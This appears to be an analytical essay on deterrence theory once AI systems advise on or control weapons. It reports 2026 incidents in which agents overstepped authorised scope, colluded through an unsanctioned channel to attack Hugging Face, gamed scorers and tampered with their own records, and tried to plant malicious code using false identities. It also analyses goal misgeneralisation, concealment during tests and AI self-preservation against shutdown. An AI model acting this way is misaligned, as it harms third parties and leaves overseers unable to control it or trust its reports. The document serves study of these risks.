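# Deterrence when AI systems with their own goals hold or guide weapons

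## What keeps deterrence stable, and where AI now sits in military command

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by convincing whoever would commit it that they should expect to lose more than they gain. States practise it with conventional armies as well as nuclear weapons, but most of its theory dates from the late 1950s and the 1960s. In those years a small group of American strategists, several of them at the RAND Corporation, tried to work out how two countries able to destroy each other might avoid doing so. Their theory is about human leaders who want some things, fear others, and try to guess what opposing leaders want and fear.

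Militaries now use artificial intelligence in the process that runs from a first warning to the release of a weapon. In 2026 the United States used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help plan a bombing campaign against Iran. As far as anyone outside government knows, no state has given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### The threat and the promise inside it

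Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to shape deterrence theory, started from a dictionary definition. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he writes that to deter is "to prevent from action by fear of consequences". Schaub (2009) restates this as a comparison the adversary makes between the expected value of complying and that of defying. A defender can influence the comparison by reducing the benefits of defiance, which is deterrence by denial, or by increasing the harm that defiance brings the adversary, which is deterrence by punishment.

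An invented example shows the difference. A neighbour values an island at 10, has an 80 per cent chance of seizing it, and would lose 3 in ships and men by trying. His expected gain is 8, so an attack leaves him 5 ahead on average. Deterrence by denial lowers his chance of success. If mines and missiles cut it to 20 per cent, his expected gain falls to 2, which is less than the 3 he would lose. If the defender instead leaves the beaches open and threatens to do damage worth 100 somewhere else, the threat stops the neighbour only if he thinks the defender is more than 5 per cent likely to carry it out. This likelihood, as the target sees it, is the threat's credibility. Nuclear damage is so great that a threat with little credibility can still deter, although a threat to destroy a country over one island may not have even that little.

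Punishment also requires more knowledge than denial does. A minefield works on anyone who sails into it, but Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that to exploit the power to hurt, one has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". The adversary also has to understand which behaviour will bring the pain and which will avert it.

The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "and if you stop, I won't." Strategists call this implied promise not to harm a target that refrains "assurance." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling saw the need for assurance most clearly in discussions of surprise attack, where an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has a stronger reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

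### Forces that survive the first blow

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning nuclear weapons does not deter an enemy who can destroy the means of delivering them. Many commentators in the 1950s thought that nuclear weapons deterred automatically, since no sane government would attack a country that had them. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied by supposing that the bombers were spread over ten bases, each in a shelter that could withstand being at the edge of a bomb crater. Each bomber would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it, so the defender would be unable to deliver its bombs.

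Deterrence therefore depends on a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and still retaliate. Wohlstetter listed six things such a force must do. It has to operate in peacetime at an affordable cost and without accidents, survive the enemy's attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Making and communicating the decision is a matter of command, while the other five are largely matters of engineering and money. An attacker who could block that decision or its communication could prevent retaliation without finding the missiles.

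When both sides can clear all six, neither gains much by going first. This is the core of strategic stability, which Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines as a situation in which two sides that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt, even in a crisis. War remains possible, but only as a deliberate choice over core interests. Many strategists add a second condition, that neither side feels pressed to race for new forces. States can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Two states may feel safe today but still build weapons that will make them unsafe, because each fears what the other will have in ten years.

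### How fear alone can start a war

The pressure to strike first can be put as a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a government believes that its rival will attack with probability *q*. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses L2. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing, on the simplifying assumption that peace is free. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of *q* × L2. If it strikes first, it loses L1, the damage done by whatever part of the rival's force survives to retaliate. Striking first looks better when

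*q* × L2 > L1, that is, when *q* > L1 / L2.

Suppose L2 is 100 and L1 is 60, so the threshold is 0.6. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent expects to lose 30 by waiting and 60 by striking, so it waits. Suppose it then gets better at tracking the rival's mobile missile launchers, so that a first strike would destroy most of the weapons that could hit back. L1 drops to 20 and the threshold to 0.2. At the same 30 per cent chance of attack, the government still expects to lose 30 by waiting but now only 20 by striking. Striking has become the option with the lower expected loss, even though neither side has become more hostile and the rival has not moved any missiles.

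The condition goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he wrote it in terms of how much a government values three outcomes (no all-out war, striking first, being struck first) and called the threshold the "critical risk". His version also allows for a loss, L0, when there is no all-out war, which makes the threshold (L1 − L0) / (L2 − L0). If a government is losing a conventional war and L0 is 40, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 20/60, or one third. This is one reason nuclear strategists worry about conventional wars that go badly.

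His own example was a proposal of the day to place American medium-range missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected sites. A surprise attack could easily destroy these missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a good deal to what the United States could do if it fired first. The Soviet loss from being struck first would rise sharply, the American loss from striking first would fall, and both thresholds would drop. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles have the opposite effect, because they keep L1 high for the attacker. If striking first would not reduce a government's losses, L1 equals L2, the threshold is 1, and the government would wait even if it were certain of attack.

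Each side's *q* also changes. If one government's threshold falls and the other notices, the second has reason to raise its estimate of being attacked, which gives the first reason to raise its own. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this "multiplier" effect could lead two entirely rational players into war. Ellsberg thought the interaction matters most when both thresholds are low; when they are at 0.9, a few rounds of mutual alarm are harmless.

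It is disputed whether AI will cut L1 as the example supposes. Horowitz gives reasons to worry. Drones could keep mobile launchers under constant watch, software could merge the feeds fast enough to track them in near real time, and sensors laid in narrow seas, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect missile submarines as they pass. He also gives reasons for doubt. A launcher will have driven off by the time its position reaches a weapon and the weapon arrives, and the attacker needs to catch all the launchers at once. Underwater drones have small batteries and poor communications, and a very large number of sensors would be needed.

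These objections seem strong for the present, but they concern what tracking systems can physically do, and the condition depends on what leaders believe. A leader who trusts an exaggerated claim about a tracking system will act on the low L1 it implies, and a rival who hears the same claim may act out of fear that it is true.

### Four roles for AI

An AI system can enter this calculation at four points. It can sense and warn, supplying somebody's estimate of *q*. It can advise, proposing options and estimating the losses each would bring. It can control a weapon within limits that people have set, such as an area, a time and a class of target. Or it can decide on force, which means making the comparison itself. How far states have gone with each role, and how much outsiders know about it, varies greatly.

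Sensing and warning systems have long used automation, but their use of AI is new. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible missile launches. Every such system faces a trade-off that Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. In 1983, the Soviet system Oko gave a false alarm when it showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Software that learns patterns from data might improve this trade-off, but Horowitz points out that it would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large stock of real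 ones.

Official statements on AI in this area give little detail. In the United States, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, has named modernising NC3 and integrating AI among the tasks now under way. His command has also invited companies and universities into an "NC3 Innovation Alliance", according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

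Outside analysts describe AI as moving slowly into nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as "starting to creep into" command and early warning. In spring 2026, Horowitz saw only early evidence, at best, of how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much machine-learning software, if any, the nuclear powers use in their warning centres.

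AI has advanced furthest in military command as a source of advice, and the Iran war is the main example. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react.

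Accounts of what the tools did come from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, describes the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven. While planners prepared the attack, the combined system reportedly proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also reportedly helped assess the results after strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the *Guardian*, adds that Palantir's system recommended weapons based on stocks and past performance, and ran automated reasoning on the legal grounds for a strike. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025. The reports do not establish how many of the proposed targets commanders struck, or how often human reviewers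 rejected one.

Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's products and gave them six months to remove the technology. The dispute was over the company's terms for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude was probably not the only language model involved in the strikes. In June the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet carried an agency report, *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), in which a senior Pentagon official claimed that the strikes had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked adversary had also used Claude, to try to target American naval forces.

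One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry, so how much any AI system contributed to the error remains unknown.

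Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries deploy AI systems like these mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not assess whether more strikes bring success. Sources told the news site Axios that by July Cooper was reporting to Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still fighting in November. A long list of targets is useful for what Schelling called brute force, but deterrence depends on knowing what the adversary values and what would make it stop, which the list does not show.

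Machines that control a weapon within set limits predate the current wave of AI. Horowitz recalls that Patriot air-defence batteries, which track and classify incoming objects at high speed, were involved in friendly-fire deaths in 2003 after crews put too much trust in the system's identification of friend and foe. More recently, Central Command has used a cheap attack drone called LUCAS and is studying the lessons, Defense Daily notes. The drone's use does not show that software chose the target, since a drone may still have a remote pilot. The most alarming case is Poseidon, a Russian unmanned underwater vehicle that President Putin described in 2018. It would carry a very large nuclear charge and could, in theory, wait for years off an enemy coast. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to service.

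No AI system is confirmed to have the last role, deciding on force, where nuclear weapons are concerned. The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that humans will keep the decision to use them. The closest case is the Soviet system Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not answer. It contained no AI, and accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In conventional war the line between advising and deciding is less clear, because an officer with a few seconds for each target may be approving a decision that the software has in effect already made.

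### Whose losses count

In the pre-emption condition, L1 and L2 are losses as the decision-maker feels them, and *q* is the decision-maker's own guess. The classical theory treats a whole country, "the Soviet Union" or "the United States", as the decision-maker. Ellsberg did list "unauthorized actions" by subordinates among the ways deterrence might fail even when the arithmetic favoured waiting, but he treated them as a leftover risk that a wide enough margin would reduce. That is a fair approximation for human subordinates, because an officer who might disobey usually has family in one of the cities at stake and wants to survive himself.

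Schelling came close to the case of an AI system with its own goals when he wrote about traffic. A driver who tries to hog the road is threatening a collision, and the threat works only if the other driver values his car or his limbs, sees the danger, and is in control of his own vehicle. Schelling adds that the threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". An AI system that held a weapon, or whose advice a commander could not check in time, would differ from an unmanned vehicle because it would have aims, which might or might not be those of the state that deployed it. Deterrence theory has always assumed that whoever controls the weapon wants what the state wants and fears what the state fears.

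## What it means for a military AI to have its own goals

Suppose a commander orders an air-defence system guarding an airfield to spare a transport aircraft that will arrive from the east at noon. The transport appears, and the system shoots it down. The system may have been pursuing an aim of its own, but investigators have several other explanations to consider first.

An AI system has its own goals if certain objectives consistently explain its behaviour and can differ from what the people it acts for want. This definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a dangerous system need not be conscious or hostile. They add that talk of a machine's desire or resentment can obscure the real causes, such as a poorly specified objective.

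A thermostat's behaviour also fits an objective, so the definition needs a way to tell when a goal explains what a system does. The psychologist William James suggested one in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but filings blocked by a card press against it for ever, while Romeo finds a way round a wall. A goal is whatever stays fixed while the means change. If engineers bar the airfield's system from firing into the eastern corridor, a system with a faulty classifier will stop shooting there. A system whose objective is better served by destroying the transport may wait until the aircraft leaves the corridor, or label it hostile and pass it to a neighbouring battery.

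The table lists this explanation alongside four others. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which contributed to the Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

| Cause | How the transport came to be shot down | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The radar or the software failed, and the system took the transport for a missile. | The logs show the wrong label. A replay with the faulty part repaired ends without a shot. |
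| Enemy tampering | An enemy altered the code or fed the radar false signals. | The installed software differs from the approved copy, or a separate radar recorded a different track. |
| Ambiguous orders | The transport came ten minutes late, when a standing order to engage unannounced aircraft seemed to apply again. | Experienced officers who read the same orders disagree about them. A clearer order ends the problem. |
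| Automation bias | The system only recommended the shot, and an operator approved it unchecked. | The operator took two seconds, approves nearly everything, and had a friendly identification on the same screen. |
| Own goals | The system identified the transport, had the order, and fired because the shot served another objective. | Equipment and orders were sound. The same choice recurs wherever that objective stands to gain, and by new means when engineers block the old ones. |

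Good records of a single firing may be enough to establish any of the first four. The last requires a pattern across many firings, and no air force will accept repeated losses of aircraft to establish one. Investigators would have to replay the engagement in simulation with the details changed, and hope that the system behaves there as it does in the field. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has listed questions for such an inquiry, including whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, but a government may have only hours to explain the shot to the aircraft's owners.

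The causes can also overlap. An enemy who corrupts the training data may give the system a goal of its own, and that goal will remain after the enemy loses access.

### Where a wrong goal comes from

Misalignment is a difference between an AI system's own goals and the wishes of its principal, the person or body it is meant to act for. One source is a badly specified objective. Suppose that in training the airfield's system gains 1 point for destroying a hostile aircraft, loses 10 when a hostile aircraft gets through and hits the airfield, and loses 2 for shooting down an aircraft it should have spared. That 2-point penalty is the only form in which the system receives the order to spare the transport. Its sensor data indicate a 20 per cent chance that the transport is an enemy in disguise. Holding fire has an expected score of 0.2 × −10, or −2. Firing has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8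 × −2, or −1.4. The system therefore fires, and on this scoring it would fire at anything with more than about a 15 per cent chance of being hostile. A commander who considers losing the transport as bad as a hit on the airfield would have set the penalty at 10, which raises the threshold to about 48 per cent.

Reward hacking occurs when a system collects its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example in which a game-playing agent circled a boat-racing course, repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Newer models do this in more elaborate ways. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training then reinforced it.

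A system can also learn the wrong goal when its training is scored correctly. Suppose that in every exercise, the aircraft on the commander's list of those to spare also answered the air-defence system's radio challenge (identification friend or foe). A system that learned to spare listed aircraft would get the same score as one that learned to spare aircraft that answer the challenge. But if a listed transport arrived with a broken transponder, the first system would spare it and the second would hit it. This could look like a malfunction even though the second system's tracking and targeting worked correctly.

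OpenAI similarly reports that it trains some agents to cooperate on a shared task, and that it later found agents cooperating even though they had separate tasks and no permission to communicate. It believes this began as a generalisation from the cooperative training.

The third source is deliberate concealment, which protects a wrong goal the system already has. If the system can predict that engineers will retrain it for firing on the transport in an exercise, it has a reason not to fire. If it spares every transport until deployment, its test record will match that of a system that intends to obey. Rewarding good behaviour in exercises may then only make the system better at recognising exercises. The evidence for concealment is thinner than for the other two sources.

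### The commander's old problem

Armed forces have always handed decisions to people whose aims might differ from their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem and divide it into two parts. The first is hidden information, which the agent has and the principal lacks. An air-defence system, for example, has the radar returns, while its commander has only a summary. The second is hidden action, which the agent takes out of the principal's sight. The commander can see a missile launch but not whether the system relabelled the radar track a second earlier. To manage these problems with human officers, states rely on inspection, promotion, courts martial and a long period of service in which to observe their behaviour.

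Nuclear weapons make the problem much harder. They must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. Most safeguards that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. A lock that needs a code from the capital makes unauthorised use less likely, but it may also prevent retaliation if an attack kills everyone who holds the code. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower favoured the "always" requirement when he gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

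States also guard against unauthorized launches with the two-person rule, under which no officer can launch alone. The rule works because two officers are unlikely to have the same reason to disobey at the same time. Two copies of one AI model have the same training and may well have the same wrong goal, so a second copy adds much less protection than a second officer.

### When it pays to delegate

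Commanders still delegate because the agent can observe things they cannot. Economists have modelled this choice since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s, and a simple version of their model applies to the airfield. The commander must choose *x*, the distance in kilometres at which the system opens fire on an approaching hostile aircraft. The right distance, θ, depends on details of each approach that only the system observes. The commander knows the average of θ and its variance, σ². His loss is the square of the error, (*x* − θ)², so a 4-kilometre error is four times as bad as a 2-kilometre one.

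If he keeps control, his best choice is the average, and his expected loss is σ². If he delegates, the system observes θ and opens fire at the distance it prefers, θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The error is then always *b* and the loss *b*². He should delegate when

*b*² < σ².

With σ = 3, keeping control costs 9. A system that always fires 2 kilometres too early costs 4, so the commander should delegate to it even though he knows that it will be wrong every time. If it fires 4 kilometres too early it costs 16, and he should set the distance himself. (A state may sometimes want an agent with different aims, for instance one more willing to retaliate than its leaders are, and a biased system can also do harm through its advice while a human keeps the decision.)

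This rule is sensible for a known subordinate, but it requires the commander to know *b*, which he doesn't with an AI system. If he has only an estimate, with mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected loss from delegating is *m*² + *v*. Suppose his best guess is still 2, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected loss is then 4 + 9 = 13, which is more than 9, so his uncertainty alone is enough reason to keep control. A human officer's record reduces *v* over the years, but a software update can replace an AI system overnight, leaving the commander with only its predecessor's record.

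The bias may also depend on the situation. Let *b* be 1 on nine days in ten and 5 on the tenth, a crisis day. The average loss from delegating is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, which looks safe, but on crisis days the loss is 25 from delegating and only 9 from keeping control. The commander would do best to delegate on ordinary days and take the decision back in a crisis, but he usually wanted the system to decide because a crisis requires speed. Tests that resemble the ordinary days make this worse, because they show only the smaller bias.

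Squared loss is the assumption that fails most badly. Under it, shooting down a nuclear-armed neighbour's transport is only a somewhat larger error than firing a little early. Suppose delegation leads to a catastrophe with probability *p*, and the catastrophe adds a loss of 1,000,000 on the same scale. With *b* = 2 and σ = 3, the condition becomes 4 + 1,000,000 × *p* < 9, so *p* must be below five in a million. A standard rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The commander would therefore need about 600,000 trials without a failure, all resembling the war he is worried about.

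Strictly, *p* should be the system's rate of catastrophe minus the commander's rate, which is not zero. People made the decision when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If the system's rate were known to be lower than the commander's, this term would favour delegation, but that is difficult to know.

### Whose goals the system should have

The rule also assumes a single principal, while the airfield's system has at least three. The commander and the state both want the airfield intact, but the state may care more about avoiding a war with the owner of the transport than about keeping the airfield. The developer trained the system and may have built in limits that neither the commander nor the state chose. Misalignment is always relative to some principal, so if the system refuses to fire without human approval, the developer can correctly say that it works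 as designed while a commander under attack correctly says that it disobeys.

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a developer may set such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and President Trump issued a ban after Anthropic kept its terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On weapons, Anthropic argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. This is an argument from hidden information, since the developer has tested the model and knows more than the buyer about how it fails. The government's case is about authority, because voters can remove a government that misuses force but cannot remove a software supplier.

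The developer and the state could both be right if the developer is the better judge of what the model can safely do and the state is the only legitimate judge of what it should do. To divide authority this way, the developer would have to disclose what it knows, and the state would have to accept some of it as binding. The ban did not produce such an arrangement. It also showed that a state cannot change its agent quickly, since American forces reportedly still used Claude in the Iran war after the order.

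Both parties can read the terms of a contract. But a developer also shapes a model through training, and a government that buys the model cannot easily tell which limits the training produced or which of those the developer intended.

### What frontier agents did in 2026

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents controlled a weapon. They were general-purpose language models with access to software tools. They are relevant to the airfield case because they exceeded limits that their developers and testers had set.

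In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the results for the safety organisation METR, with help from Redwood Research, which also works on safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cyber misuse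 filters.

Most of the table's explanations fit this case badly. No outsider had tampered with the agents, and no operator was approving their actions. The agents worked skillfully for days, which makes a simple malfunction unlikely. Each agent had instructions to use one specified weakness in one target, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

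The investigators' evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the automated scorer that would mark the task, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI system sorted the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The agents already knew how to produce an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained the answer. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score." The best explanation of the attack is therefore that the agents wanted a good mark from a scorer that existed only in their reasoning.

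Some of the behaviour does not fit even that objective. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, alongside reward hacking, persistence at apparently impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. One agent paused over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". But a few agents declined to take part, and one that proposed writing to a real researcher dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it.

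The findings on concealment are mixed. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale. Their stated aim was to fool the scorer, and signs that they intended to fool people were rare and weak. However, the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

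A second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to win over the person who maintained it. He refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Even if none of the 122 runs had included such actions, the 3/*n* rule would only have put the rate of such behaviour below about 2.5 per cent.

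In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. The press accounts give no rates, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two of how often such behaviour occurs.

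OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behaviour shows why such problems are hard to train away. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. Nuclear planners would recognise the conflict, since their weapons must always work when authorised and never otherwise. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and train it further, rewarding the right behaviour. Whether this gives the model the right goal or only better test results depends on how well the new rewards capture what OpenAI wants.

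### Goals, or artefacts of the tests?

Many people who have looked at these incidents see no goals in them beyond the task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would not have allowed. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task and hidden information because that helped.

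A more sceptical objection, which has considerable support, is that the testers produced the behaviour themselves. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. AISI had given its agents open internet access, turned off the developers' filters and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, its faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI also cannot say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

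Faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour, though. Some of AISI's agents went outside the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended, and the Hugging Face agents wrote down the limit before they crossed it. A system that had merely misread its instructions would not do that. The artificial conditions show that the behaviour depends on context, which is the problem of a shifting *b*, but they do not show that the agents had no objective. In the behavioural sense, their objective was a passing mark, and they pursued it by changing means when their first approach failed. That objective was tied to one task, and these cases do not establish that an agent would carry an aim from one task to the next.

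The conditions that the sceptics blame are also common in war. Commanders set tasks that turn out to be impossible, the enemy creates obstacles, and a military that wants a model to plan attacks has a reason to remove the filters that block such planning. But a military can also choose the instructions and controls around its agents, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, and a hundredfold reduction would be valuable if it held up against an enemy. How much of this applies to the airfield depends on what is installed there. A battery that runs fixed rules over radar tracks cannot look for another route to its objective, but a language-model agent with authority to rewrite the battery's target list can.

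## Whether a threat can deter the AI itself

Schelling's traffic example and the need for assurance together imply that a threat can deter a target only if the target values what the threat would destroy, understands the threat, expects to be spared if it refrains, and is able to refrain. Human leaders usually meet these four conditions well enough that strategists argue mostly about credibility. An AI system that commands forces, or whose advice commanders accept without much checking, could fail any of them.

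Such a system might face threats from two sources. A rival state can threaten the country that deployed it, and the system's own government or developer can threaten to shut it down or retrain it.

### When the AI gives the losses less weight

Suppose an attack would gain a state 20, but the rival would retaliate with probability 0.5 and do damage worth 100. A leader who counts the whole loss expects 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −30 and holds back. Suppose instead that the decision belongs to an AI system that has the same information and agrees about the probabilities, but gives the state's cities a tenth of the weight the leader does. It expects 20 − 0.5 × 10 = +15, so it attacks.

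A rival's usual answer to a failing threat is to make it more credible. That does not help here, because the AI would still expect 20 − 10 = +10 if retaliation were certain. If *w* is the weight the system puts on the damage, it attacks whenever

20 > *w* × 0.5 × 100, that is, when *w* < 0.4.

If an attack would gain only 4, the same system expects 4 − 5 = −1 and holds back, as the leader would. Its record in minor crises could therefore look perfectly cautious even though the problem remains.

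The rival could threaten more damage, but the damage would have to exceed 400, and 100 may already represent most of the country's cities. Deterrence by denial is more promising because it does not depend on how the AI values cities. Defences that cut the expected gain from 20 to 4 would stop this system. Such defences are hard to build against nuclear missiles, which is largely why nuclear states rely on punishment.

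A threat can still fail when a human makes the decision, if the AI supplies the estimates. If the system puts the chance of retaliation at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the leader, who gives full weight to the loss of every city, now expects 20 − 10 = +10 and orders the attack despite fearing the retaliation that the rival threatened.

### An AI that wants to keep running

A rival might do better by threatening the AI's own hardware. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives a common argument for expecting such a threat to influence an AI. More power, autonomy and resources usually help a system pursue whatever goal it has, and it cannot pursue that goal once someone has turned it off.

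But a system that holds back from attack to protect itself may also hold back from retaliation. Suppose an enemy has struck, and the system has orders to strike back. It values carrying out the order at 10, but it believes there is a 0.5 chance that the enemy would respond by destroying its data centre, a loss it values at 50. Retaliating therefore has an expected value of 10 − (0.5 × 50) = −15, so the system does nothing. An enemy that foresaw this would not be deterred from striking first. If it would gain 20 from striking and lose 100 from retaliation, it holds back only while it thinks retaliation is more than 20 per cent likely. It could make retaliation even less likely by telling the system in advance that it would spare the data centre if the system did not strike back.

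How much a system would lose if one data centre were destroyed also depends on its copies elsewhere. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best treated as one decision-maker. Destroying one copy in a thousand would then do that decision-maker very little harm, because the others would keep pursuing the same goal. A threat to delete every copy would be a stronger deterrent, but whoever made it would have to find them all. A government that also used the model for logistics and intelligence would disable much of its own military by carrying out the threat.

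If each copy instead cares only about its own task, shutting one down gives the next no reason to behave differently. A short task can also end before the punishment arrives, so an agent that wants a good mark within the hour loses nothing if engineers delete it tomorrow. A threat to end a single run would probably have done little to deter the Hugging Face agents that risked their own tasks to help others.

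### Understanding the threat and being able to stop

A language model can read an ultimatum, unlike an air-defence battery that runs fixed rules, and it can probably also work out what the sender wants. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 performed at or above human level on most tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

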